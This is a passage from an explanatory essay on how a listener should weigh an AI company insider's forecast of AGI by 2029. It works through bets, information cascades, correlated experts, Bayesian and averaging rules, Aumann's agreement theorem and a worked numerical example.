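Giving up equity is even harder to interpret. An employee who expects the company to build AGI by 2029 has a good reason to keep the shares, which could become enormously valuable. Giving them up may mean that the employee distrusts the company, or that they think money won't matter for much longer. An apparent sacrifice may also bring a benefit or involve little loss. A delay can please regulators, for instance, or the company may have had to wait for chips anyway.

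A bet tests a probability more directly, if its terms are right. When someone online gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, another commenter offered to pay the forecaster $3,000 if employment in knowledge work was collapsing by the end of that year, in return for $1,000 if it wasn't. At 25% this bet breaks even, so even a sincere forecaster had no reason to take it. The bet was also on employment rather than AGI.

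Another problem with bets on AGI is that the person who expects it gets paid only after it arrives, when money may be less useful. The listener can solve this by paying first. Suppose the listener gives the acquaintance $1,000 now and gets back $1,600 at the end of 2029 if there is no AGI. An acquaintance who puts the chance of AGI by then at 50% expects to repay $800 on average, and a listener who puts it at 20% expects to receive $1,280, so both should be happy with the bet. An acquaintance who refuses may dislike betting with friends, or may not quite believe their own estimate.

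### Short timelines without reasons, 2017 to 2019

Between 2017 and 2019, short timelines spread among people who worried about AI risk, although few of them had heard the reasons. Ben Pace, who helped to run the forum LessWrong, recalled in 2019 that around the time of a 2017 AI conference, people seemed very worried but rarely explained why. Many of the best-informed recommended not sharing information about timelines at all. They had a respectable motive, because a detailed argument that AGI is close may contain hints about how to build it.

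Pace compared the community to a herd fleeing a jaguar. Most of the animals never see the jaguar and run because the others are running, which is often sensible. He had noticed the same thing at unfamiliar railway stations, where he was sometimes first off the train, guessed which way the exit was and found everyone following him. With timelines, it bothered him that the people at the front wouldn't say what they had seen.

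This is an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others hold it. It can happen even if everyone behaves reasonably. Suppose each passenger has a private hunch about the exit that is right 60% of the time, and the first two both turn left. The third has a hunch that the exit is on the right, but two hunches outweigh one, so the third turns left as well. Everyone after that does the same, whatever their own hunches, so their choices add no evidence beyond the first two. There is a 16% chance that the first two are both wrong, in which case everyone goes the wrong way.

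Some of the reasons were public. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, had announced that its research staff now thought AGI before 2035 moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had published essays about his reasoning. But the person whose question prompted Pace's account replied that these statements didn't sound like what they had heard in private.

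According to one rumour, the alarm came from what a single researcher had said at the 2017 conference. Pace had heard this from people he thought had been there. Another participant in the discussion said it was not even remotely reasonable to claim that the institute's staff were deferring to that researcher. The discussion didn't settle where the alarm had come from.

A belief that spreads in this way can still be true. A reader of *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a forum post from 2022, recalled hearing from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI was about to reach a certain milestone. Asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying it. The reader traced the claim through some of them to Demis Hassabis. His forecast came true about a year later. The reader had heard one forecast repeated by more than a dozen people, and it was as reliable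 as Hassabis was.

### How many sources there are

Asking people for their independent impressions, meaning what they would believe without deferring to anyone else, avoids this kind of double counting. An independent impression can draw on other people's arguments if the person has examined them and finds them convincing, but not on the mere fact that other people hold a view.

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* suggests that only a small fraction of the people who report timelines have formed their own view, and that the timelines they report may all come from the same ten or so people. It recommends asking anyone who gives a date how they arrived at it. Useful answers include "I put my own numbers into a published model for half an hour and got 2030" and "I just go with what one forecaster says".

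*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports on a survey that asked 91 forum users whom they deferred to. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Clarke suspected there was more deference than the answers showed, because some of the people named less often probably deferred to those named more often. Respondents may also have overstated their independence, since having one's own view is admired.

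One reader of the 2022 post observed that someone who hears a technical argument for a date may honestly believe the argument persuaded them when it was the person making it. A forecaster quoted in *broad timelines* tries to reduce this influence by stating probabilities close to their own view. Taking other people's opinions into account gives this forecaster a somewhat later median but also a higher chance of AGI very soon.

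Several people who share some of their errors are worth fewer people who don't. Suppose each of n forecasters makes errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. The variance of their average is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one person's error. With m independent forecasters it would be 1/m times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

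m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five insiders with a correlation (r) of 0.8 count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent sources. Adding more insiders hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

| Correlation between errors | 5 people count as | 20 people count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

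Researchers have known for decades that correlated sources add limited information. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called the upper limits on that precision and value "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, explained why one more correlated expert usually adds very little. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) also reports that the average forecast of professional economic forecasters improves less and less as more of them join.

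*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) derived the formula for experts who state probabilities, so it can be applied to likelihood ratios. If one insider's forecast has a likelihood ratio of 2, five independent insiders who agree have a combined ratio of 2⁵, or 32, and move a listener from 10% to 78%. With a correlation of 0.8, the exponent falls from 5 to 1.19 and the combined ratio to about 2.3. The listener then reaches only 20%, compared with 18% after hearing one insider.

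Unanimity is therefore much less reassuring than it seems. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If the advisers were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.5 in the model behind their answers, all 14 were wrong about once in 66 questions.

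Nobody has measured the correlation between insiders' timelines, so 0.8 is a guess. The correlation is probably high among colleagues who use the same internal models and talk regularly. The acquaintance has said that most close colleagues give similar dates, and the listener can ask where those dates come from. If five colleagues base their dates on the same test result, the listener should count that result once. Their five interpretations of it may be worth a little more than one if they formed them independently.

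Outsiders' forecasts can also share sources. For example, Lifland et al. and Davidson both drew on METR's assessment of Anthropic. If the acquaintance works at Anthropic, their forecast may rest on some of the same data, so all three forecasts may partly reflect the same autumn at one company.

The formula applies equally to people who expect AGI late. If the errors of LEAP's 339 experts have a correlation of only 0.2, the panel counts as about five independent people. The forecaster who said that people with short timelines often keep quiet also suspected that information cascades make timelines longer on average, because people defer to a respectable consensus. As evidence, the forecaster cited an informal poll in which readers' own views put AGI earlier than the views they held after taking everyone else into account. This evidence is weak because people who answer such polls are hardly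 typical, but the listener has the same reason to ask a sceptic where their date came from.

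## Rules for combining an insider's estimate with a base rate

A listener who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, and then hears an estimate of 50% from the acquaintance, could update to 14%, 25% or 40%, depending on the rule they use. Each rule assumes something different about how the acquaintance arrived at 50%.

### Moving from the average towards the expert

Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the average outcome in the reference class and moving towards the expert's estimate only as far as such estimates have proved accurate:

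corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes, which is 0 if the estimates were useless and 1 if they were perfect. Few experts know their own correlation, so Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking a publisher how often they could tell which of two manuscripts would sell better. A publisher who could do so 80% of the time gets a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. If similar books sell 4,000 copies on average and the publisher predicts 12,000, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800.

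An expert's estimate can be useful and still leave the outcome very uncertain. The range of likely sales for one book is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for its class, where ρ is the correlation between the expert's estimates and actual sales. A ρ of 0.4 moves the forecast 40% of the way from the class average to the expert's estimate but narrows the range by only 8%.

The correction goes too far if the expert has already adjusted the estimate toward the average. To check, Kahneman and Tversky would ask a publisher forecasting a book's sales what share of manuscripts impressed them more than this one, and what share of books sell more than they predict this one will. If both answers are 5%, the publisher has matched the prediction to the impression, and the forecast needs correcting.

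The rule works best for quantities that recur. Suppose a company's new models have gained an average of eight points on a capability index, the acquaintance expects the next one to gain 16, and such forecasts have had a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 with the results. The corrected forecast is 12 points. But AGI has no class average and no history of forecasts with known outcomes, so the listener would have to make up a value for ρ. Kahneman and Tversky also warned that nobody had systematically tested their procedure, and that people can overestimate ρ because they remember strong first impressions that proved right.

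### How likely the acquaintance was to say it

Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds that AGI is near by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the insider would give a short timeline if AGI were near, divided by the probability that they would give the same timeline if it were not. The second probability matters most.

Some insiders would give a short timeline whatever the evidence, out of loyalty, temperament or deference to colleagues. Call their share s. Among the others, let a be the chance of saying "50% by the end of 2029" if AGI really is that close, and b the chance if it isn't. Then

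likelihood ratio = (s + (1 − s) × a) / (s + (1 − s) × b)

The table uses invented values of 60% for a and 10% for b.

| Share who would say it anyway | Likelihood ratio | A starting 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 40% |
| 10% | 3.4 | 27% |
| 30% | 1.9 | 18% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 14% |

If even a small share of insiders would make the remark anyway, it becomes much less informative, because false alarms are otherwise rare. If one insider in ten would, the chance of a false alarm nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%.

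Sometimes the listener should simply adopt the other person's probability. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose 60% chance of rain becomes his own. Weather forecasters deserve this trust, since Kahneman and Tversky cite studies in which their ranges for the next day's temperature were right about as often as they should have been, probably because they make similar forecasts every day and soon learn the result. When other people give ranges that they are 98% sure contain some quantity, they are typically wrong more than a quarter of the time, and nobody has had a weather forecaster's practice at predicting AGI.

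Elga then imagines that he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and that the forecaster, who doesn't know this, gives rain a 5% chance. He should work out what chance she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or ignore it. The listener may likewise know things the acquaintance has overlooked, such as how insiders' earlier forecasts turned out.

A more extreme forecast is not always stronger evidence. Elga, for example, would stop deferring to a forecaster who was confident that it would rain eggplants. Similarly, if an insider were certain that AGI would arrive next Tuesday, most listeners would rightly trust the insider less instead of expecting AGI sooner.

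The main weakness of Bayes' rule here is that the listener has to guess s, a and b. But it makes them guess how common false alarms are, which people can easily forget to do when they simply decide whether to trust an insider.

### Averaging the probabilities

The simplest rule is a weighted average:

combined probability = w × insider's probability + (1 − w) × starting probability

The weight w can be read as the chance that the insider's model of AI progress is right. Suppose AGI by the end of 2029 has a 50% chance if that model is right and 10% if it is wrong. A listener who thinks the model has a one-in-four chance of being right should put the chance of AGI by then at 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10%, or 20%.

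On this reading, a listener who takes the acquaintance's model seriously can't end up with a tiny probability, however confident the sceptics are. A weight of one in four gives at least 12.5%. The rule works less well if the insider and the sceptics are each partly right, or if they have different but relevant evidence. The average always lies between their two estimates, even when the combined evidence justifies a probability above or below both.

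### Averaging the log-odds

The log-odds of a claim are the natural logarithm of its odds. Averaging these instead of the probabilities is the same as multiplying powers of the odds:

combined odds = (insider's odds)^w × (starting odds)^(1 − w)

The two averages are similar when both estimates are moderate, but far apart when one estimate is extreme. The table combines the acquaintance's 50% with other estimates at equal weight.

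| Other estimate | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, a cautious listener | 30% | 25% |
| 5%, implied by the LEAP panel | 28% | 19% |
| 0.8%, Davidson's count of years | 25% | 8% |
| 0%, a sceptic who is certain | 25% | 0% |

Replacing 5% with 0.8% barely changes the average of the probabilities because the difference is only about four percentage points. But it cuts the odds by a factor of 6.5, which lowers the average of the log-odds much more. The right choice depends on why the estimate is so low. If a source has strong evidence against AGI, averaging the log-odds gives its confidence the weight it should have. If the low figure comes from a simple model that could easily be wrong, averaging the probabilities is safer. Davidson's 0.8% comes from such a model, so it shouldn't pull the result down to 8%.

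### When two forecasts justify a more extreme one

If two people each say 90%, both averages are 90%. A forum review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a 1982 economics paper, uses a coin to show why this can be too low. The coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on the favoured side 90% of the time. Abigail and Benjamin each see a different flip, and both flips come up heads, so each gives a 90% chance that the coin favours heads.

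If they saw different flips, the two results together give odds of 9 × 9, or 81 to 1, which is about 99%. If they saw the same flip, the answer is still 90%. If they don't know which, and both are equally likely, the answer is 94%.

In general, if two people start from the same odds and then see separate evidence,

combined odds = first person's odds × second person's odds / starting odds

Dividing by the starting odds prevents the shared starting point from being counted twice. For the coin, the starting odds are 1, so the combined forecast moves further from 50%. People who run forecasting tournaments sometimes make this adjustment mechanically by multiplying the average log-odds by a number greater than 1. In one forum discussion, a commenter said this improves the combined forecasts of ordinary participants but worsens those of superforecasters. Another suggested that superforecasters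 may already have accounted for each other's information.

Mechanically pushing a combined AGI forecast away from 50% can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose two insiders both start at 5%, see separate evidence and each reach 20%. Bayes' rule gives a combined probability of 54%, but pushing 20% further from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by 1.5 gives 11%. The forecast should move away from the insiders' shared starting probability, and 50% is relevant only if they started there. If they saw the same test result, or share errors for other reasons, the forecast should move much less than this calculation implies.

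### What a bare number reveals

The acquaintance's 50% estimate can be informative even though the reasons for it are secret. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted by Econlib, call a person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows" in their description of a theorem by Robert Aumann.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered two people who start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. If their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two numbers, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

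The proof uses the set of situations that are possible given what is common knowledge between the two. If it is common knowledge that the acquaintance says 50%, then the acquaintance would say 50% in every situation in the set, so AGI must arrive by 2029 in 50% of them, weighted by how likely they are. If it is also common knowledge that the listener says 10%, AGI must arrive by 2029 in 10% of the same situations, which is a contradiction.

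People can reach agreement without sharing their evidence. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two such people who take turns stating their probabilities will end up with the same one, if each could have received only finitely many different pieces of information. This is almost always the probability they would have reached by sharing their evidence. When the listener still says 10% after hearing 50%, the acquaintance learns something about the strength of the listener's evidence, and the listener learns from the acquaintance's reply in the same way. They may repeat the same two numbers many times before one suddenly agrees with the other.

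A precise probability can reveal a secret, so an employee with confidential test results has a good reason to round theirs. The forum review gives an example in which Alex and Bella each roll a slightly loaded die in private and estimate the chance that they rolled the same number. Each die lands on six 17.0% of the time and on every other number slightly less often. If Alex says 17.0%, Bella knows that Alex rolled a six. With fair dice, Alex would say one in six whatever the roll, and Bella would learn nothing.

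A probability alone also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In Aumann's example, two people toss a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Someone who has seen one toss come up heads gives a two-thirds chance of heads on the next toss, and so does someone who has seen three heads and a tail. Suppose the listener has seen a single tail and therefore says one third. The listener should move to 50% if the other person's two thirds comes from one toss, to 57% if it comes from four tosses, and to 62% if it comes from seven heads in ten tosses.

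The listener and the acquaintance don't meet the theorem's conditions. They probably started with different probabilities, since public evidence that would put the acquaintance at 35% could leave a careful listener at 10%. The theorem also requires them to trust each other, and one conversation at a party is unlikely to make anything common knowledge. Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other's opinions often still disagree, and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic biases like those Kahneman and Tversky had described.

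Real people also can't do the reasoning the theorem requires. The forum reviewer imagines hearing that someone's probability is now 70% and being unable to work out what that implies about their evidence. The reviewer concludes that people need to share their observations and analysis to reach agreement. The acquaintance can't share all of these, but can say how many separate results the 50% estimate depends on.

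An insider who never changes their estimate may know everything relevant or may not be listening, so their stubbornness doesn't show who is right. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that almost any finite exchange of probabilities could be the start of a perfectly rational conversation. The only exception is when one person claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. In one of their examples, an expert keeps saying 75% while the other person says 25% twice and then switches to 75%.

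### Splitting the difference with a peer

Philosophers have mostly studied a different case, in which two people disagree despite having the same evidence and being equally good at judging it. Elga argues that each should give the other's conclusion the same weight as their own. He reasons that otherwise I could assume in each disagreement that my friend probably made the mistake, and after enough disagreements conclude that I am the better judge, without ever checking who was right.

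Kelly explains the appeal of this equal-weight view in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, then rejects it. If two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, the owner of the first shouldn't favour it just because it is theirs. Kelly notes that the philosopher David Christensen is also sympathetic to splitting the difference. In Kelly's example, an agnostic gives the existence of God a 50% chance and an atheist gives it 10%, so the view tells both to say 30%. The acquaintance and a cautious listener have the same two numbers, so it would tell them to say 30% too.

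Kelly objects that the evidence still counts after two people learn that they disagree. In earlier work he argued that how far each should change their estimate depends on whose opinion fitted the evidence better to begin with. Suppose two people read METR's assessment of Anthropic, and one of them mistakes a faster rate of progress for a larger research staff. If they split the difference, the careful reader moves as far as the careless one. Kelly also argues that the same evidence can make slightly different probabilities reasonable. If I say 70%, you say a little less, and each of us already regards the other's answer as reasonable, he sees no reason for either of us to move.

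Kelly is probably right about what the evidence supports, but that doesn't help people work out which of them has misread it. When the evidence is public, the listener and the acquaintance can compare their reasoning and look for the mistake, but when it is confidential, the listener has to go by the acquaintance's general reliability.

Another problem with splitting the difference, which Wilson raises in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, is that the result can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the listener says 10%, the acquaintance says 50%, and both then learn a fact with a likelihood ratio of 3. If they average first, they get 30%, and the new fact raises it to 56%. If they update on the fact first, they reach 25% and 75%, which average to 50%.

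The discrepancy disappears if the weights are the chances that each person's model is right, because the weights should then also be updated on the new fact. If that fact has a 90% chance of appearing when AGI is near and 30% otherwise, the acquaintance gave it a 60% chance of appearing and the listener gave it 36%. The acquaintance's weight should rise from 50% to 62.5%, and the combined estimate is 56% whether the averaging comes before or after the update. Averaging the log-odds with fixed weights also gives the same result in either order, 50%.

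The equal-weight view can also undermine itself. Philosophers disagree about it, so someone who gives its critics' opinions equal weight should become less confident in it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts this objection to views that always require people to compromise. He thinks people can still coherently compromise on many subjects while refusing to compromise on how to handle disagreement itself.

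### How modest the listener should be

The same dispute continued in online forums under the name of epistemic modesty. One writer defended a strong version, in which people should give their own opinion no more weight than an equally capable person's, and give more weight to the opinions of people who know more about the subject. The writer imagined two equally good judges who put the chance that a tree is an oak at 80% and 40%. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees would say 60%, and on this view the judges have no better reason than the onlooker to favour either estimate.

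The writer has a useful test for private evidence, which is to predict what the experts would believe if they saw it. The listener can ask the acquaintance for this prediction. If the acquaintance thinks their evidence would move the LEAP panel from 5% to 8%, the implied likelihood ratio is only about 1.7. Even that may be too high, because people tend to overrate their own discoveries.

A well-known critic of modesty replied that people shouldn't ignore what they know about themselves. People spend about a third of their lives asleep and often don't realise that they are dreaming. Someone who considered only their belief that they are awake would have to give a 33% chance that they are asleep, but anyone reading this has much better evidence. Similarly, the fact that most insiders have been too early is relevant to the acquaintance's forecast, but the listener can also find out other things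 about the acquaintance.

The critic accepts deference to a particular person whose judgement has proved good, even when other people would have trusted the critic more. The critic once spent about two months writing a script for a class on sunk costs, against the advice of a colleague who wanted to find volunteers and improvise. The class failed, and the critic became more hesitant to disagree with that colleague.

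The modest position suits most listeners better because they have no record of predicting AI progress more accurately than the experts. But they still have to decide who the experts are. The defender of modesty gives the example of the early 1940s, when most explosives specialists would have said that a vastly more powerful bomb was not coming soon. The physicists of the Manhattan Project knew otherwise. An outsider who deferred to the larger group would have been wrong because the relevant evidence was secret. The acquaintance may be in the physicists' position, although people working on secret projects that failed would have felt much the same.

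### Answers that are more popular than expected

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) devised a way to find an informed minority without knowing who belongs to it (*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*). They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large, famous city in the state. A minority said no, probably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg.

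Prelec and colleagues also asked everyone to predict how other people would answer. Those who said "yes" expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who said "no" expected to be outnumbered. "No" therefore got a larger share of the votes than people had predicted on average, which made it the "surprisingly popular" answer, and it was correct. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, because the two groups were about equally confident.

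In the simplified model, 90% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say "yes" if it weren't. People know both figures but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say "yes." If 60% actually do, that is fewer than predicted, so the method selects "no."

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. The art results are the most relevant to AGI. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel recognised it only 10% of the time. Everyone knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared knowledge once for each person. If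 AI experts all know about the field's failed forecasts, a vote among them could likewise give that history too much weight relative to new evidence.

Prelec and colleagues say the method can be used for forecasts, where the answer isn't yet known, if the question is about present evidence, such as "Given current evidence, is AGI by the end of 2029 more likely than not?" If 25% of researchers said yes, but researchers predicted on average that 15% would, yes would be surprisingly popular. In theory, the method then selects the answer that best fits the evidence people have, though that answer may still turn out to be wrong.

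A survey on AGI could easily break the method's assumptions. Respondents need a fair idea of how many people would say "yes" if AGI were near and how many would if it weren't, but nobody has seen either case resolved. Opinion has also moved quickly in 2026. If short timelines spread through an information cascade faster than people noticed, "yes" would become surprisingly popular without any new evidence. The method would also give only a yes or no, which the listener would still have to turn into a probability.

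The method needs many respondents, so it can't be applied to one acquaintance. But the listener can still use its second question and ask the acquaintance what share of LEAP's experts would give AGI by 2029 at least a 50% chance. An acquaintance who predicts the panel's answers well and can explain them is probably not just repeating what colleagues say. This is only weak evidence in the acquaintance's favour, because cranks also know that most experts disagree with them.

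### Choosing a rule

| Situation | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| The insider predicts a quantity that recurs, and past forecasts are on record | Kahneman and Tversky's correction |
| The insider has evidence that the listener lacks | Bayes' rule |
| Two models of AI progress conflict, and either could be wrong | Weighted average of probabilities |
| Several reliable sources each have separate evidence | Multiply their likelihood ratios, from a shared starting probability |
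| Sources draw on much the same evidence, and any extreme estimate has good support | Average of log-odds |
| Two equally reliable people disagree about the same evidence | Equal weight, after checking each other's reasoning |
| Someone can survey many insiders and outsiders | The "surprisingly popular" method |

The acquaintance's forecast fits two of these situations. The 35% they would give on public evidence is an opinion about facts everyone can see, so the listener can average it with other such opinions. It should get less than half the weight, because LEAP's experts and the forecasters with published models have also judged those facts. The increase from 35% to 50% comes from evidence the listener hasn't seen, so Bayes' rule is the right tool for that part.

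Whichever rules the listener uses, they should make each correction only once. Suppose they start at 10% and lower the likelihood ratio from 6 to 1.9 because many insiders would give a short timeline anyway. Their estimate then rises to 18%. If they average this with their original 10% because insiders are unreliable, they get 14%. They have now discounted the forecast twice for the same reason.

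## A worked example from the first report to later revision

The acquaintance put the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 at 50% if there is no long pause, and at 35% on public evidence alone. The listener can now apply every step to this forecast. The likelihood ratios and weights below are illustrative guesses, and readers should replace them with their own.

### From 5% to an answer

Suppose the listener starts at 5%, the figure implied by the LEAP panel's answers in the spring. This figure leaves out everything since May, but it suits a cautious person who doubts that the news has changed the odds much. With a likelihood ratio of 3, odds of 1 to 19 become 3 to 19, or about 14%. A ratio of 2 gives 10%, and a ratio of 10 gives 34%.

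A likelihood ratio of 3 is high for a forecast given without reasons. In Redwood Research's post on large software tasks, Greenblatt described moving to "substantially shorter" timelines, with the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 rising from about 15% to just under 30%. That change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. A listener who uses 3 therefore updates more on one remark than Greenblatt, who studies AI progress for a living, did on the evidence behind that revision.

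The table also shows the two averages, with a weight of 0.2 on the acquaintance. The last row separates the acquaintance's public and confidential evidence. It averages their 35% with the starting probability, using the same weight, then applies a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the confidential evidence. This ratio is lower than the 1.9 implied by the acquaintance's own figures because insiders can misread their evidence.

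| Method | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of 2 | 10% | 33% |
| Likelihood ratio of 3 | 14% | 43% |
| Likelihood ratio of 10 | 34% | 71% |
| Average of probabilities | 14% | 26% |
| Average of log-odds | 9% | 25% |
| Average for public evidence, then a ratio of 1.5 | 16% | 31% |

The 20% column is for a listener who has considered this year's news and given the published models some weight. Other forecasters gave similar probabilities months ago. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists a February 2026 Metaculus forecast of 25% by 2029, and about 28% by 2030 from Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record. Their definitions of AGI vary, so these figures support the 20% only loosely.

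A listener who starts at 5% ends at 14% either by applying a likelihood ratio of 3 or by taking an average that moves them a fifth of the way to the acquaintance's 50%. From 20%, the likelihood ratio gives 43% and the average gives 26%, because the average moves a listener less when they start closer to the acquaintance's estimate. Using the same ratio for both listeners assumes that the report is equally strong evidence for each. That's probably wrong, since the listener at 20% has already counted much of what the acquaintance knows and should use a smaller ratio.

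The 71% figure suggests a mistake, because the acquaintance has seen both the public and the private evidence and puts the probability at only 50%. A listener can justify a higher figure only with evidence for AGI that the acquaintance lacks. Starting from 20%, any likelihood ratio above 4 gives a figure above 50%.

### Which input matters most

Under Bayes' rule, doubling either the starting odds or the likelihood ratio doubles the final odds, so the input that matters most is the one the listener is least sure of. This table starts from a probability of 5% and a likelihood ratio of 3, which give 14%, and changes one input at a time. The row for the weight uses the average of probabilities instead of Bayes' rule.

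| Input | Values tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 5% to 30% | 14% to 56% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 to 6 | 7% to 24% |
| Weight on the acquaintance | 0.1 to 0.4 | 10% to 23% |
| Chance of a pause long enough to rule out AGI by 2029 | 0% to 20% | 14% to 11% |

The starting probability affects the answer most, and the listener can improve it without the acquaintance's help. Spending an evening studying public evidence may well change the answer more than spending it working out how far to trust the acquaintance.

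### Other insiders and other reports

Suppose a second person on the acquaintance's team also says 50%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the two count as 1.1 independent people, and the ratio rises from 3 to 3.4. The listener who started at 5% and moved to 14% after the first report now moves to 15%.

An insider at a rival company has different test results but reads the same news as the first insider and may go to the same parties. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, the two count as about 1.5 independent people, which gives a ratio of 5.4 and a probability of 22%.

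A listener can judge an acquaintance's claim better if it names a result. Suppose the acquaintance says that an unreleased model completes 70% of the Remote Labor Index's projects to a professional standard. Anthropic reported 41% in November, and at the past year's rate, public scores would reach 70% in about five months. A listener who has extrapolated that trend already expects a jump this large, so the ratio is barely above 1.

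Suppose instead the insider says an unreleased model has run a café for three months without human help. Released models struggle with such work, and no benchmark trend predicts this result. If companies would already have such a model in 30% of the cases where AGI arrives by the end of 2029, and in 3% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the listener's probability of AGI by that date rises from 5% to 34%. If another 3% of insiders would say this in either case because they had misheard or exaggerated, the ratio falls to 33/6, or 5.5, and the probability to 22%.

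The ratio for the café replaces the ratio of 3 for the forecast alone, because the café is presumably a large part of why the acquaintance says 50%. Multiplying the two ratios would give 61%.

An insider can also have a longer timeline than the surveys. The scorecard lists Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, as expecting AGI in about a decade. If an insider gave a 2% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, the forecast would be more informative because it goes against the usual selection for optimism. Suppose 5% of insiders would say this if AGI were near and 20% would say it otherwise. Hearing it should then cut a listener's odds that AGI is near to a quarter of what they were. A listener who started at 5% drops to 1.3%, and one who started at 20% drops to 6%. In odds, the drop from 5% to 1.3% is as large as a rise from 5% to 17%, though it is much smaller in percentage points.

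### A year without AGI

Suppose 2027 ends without AGI. The listener had given the acquaintance's model of AI progress a 20% chance of being right, and otherwise expected a 5% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. With constant yearly chances, a year without AGI had a 79% probability on the acquaintance's model and 98% on the other. The chance that the acquaintance's model is right is now

(0.2 × 0.79) / (0.2 × 0.79 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 0.17

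or 17%. Even if all three years pass without AGI, it only falls to 12%.

The listener's probability of AGI by the end of 2029 falls faster, from 14% to 9% after the first year. Most of that drop occurs because only two years are left, and the probability would fall nearly as far even if the listener still trusted the acquaintance as much as before.

The acquaintance should have revised the forecast too. Their curve had a 10% chance of AGI in 2027, so after that year passed without it, the chance by the end of 2029 should be (0.5 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or 44%. If they still say 50%, they should have seen evidence for a shorter timeline in the meantime. They could push the date back a year and say "50% by the end of 2030" without having changed their mind, because their original curve, updated the same way, implies 51% for that date.

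### Scoring a nearer prediction

The acquaintance also gave a 60% chance that, by the end of 2027, an outside evaluator's central estimate would show AI progress at a frontier company to be at least four times as fast as its historical rate. The listener gave a 20% chance, which we can treat as the probability of that result if the acquaintance's model is wrong.

| What happens | Chance that the acquaintance's model is right |
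|---|---|
| Before any of this | 20% |
| No AGI by the end of 2027 | 17% |
| No AGI by the end of 2029 | 12% |
| The prediction about research speed comes true | 43% |
| The prediction about research speed fails | 11% |

If the acquaintance's prediction about research speed failed, that would count against them slightly more than if three years passed without AGI, and the listener would find out two years sooner.

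In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano recorded a real comparison of this kind between his forecast and Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. They scored the outcome in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With forecasts of exactly 8% and 16%, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or one bit, if it happened, and Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, if it didn't. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

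Christiano first suggested that someone who trusted the two equally should then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. A reader thought 5% more would be closer, because neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano agreed that doubling was unreasonable as general advice, since the bet compared a few hours' thought on each side, not their whole views of AI. Similarly, if the acquaintance's 60% was a casual guess, the 43% in the table is too high.

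The event itself can matter more than who predicted it. Christiano said in advance that an AI winning a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds. A fourfold speed-up in AI research would also be strong evidence that AGI is near, even if the acquaintance had never mentioned a speed-up.

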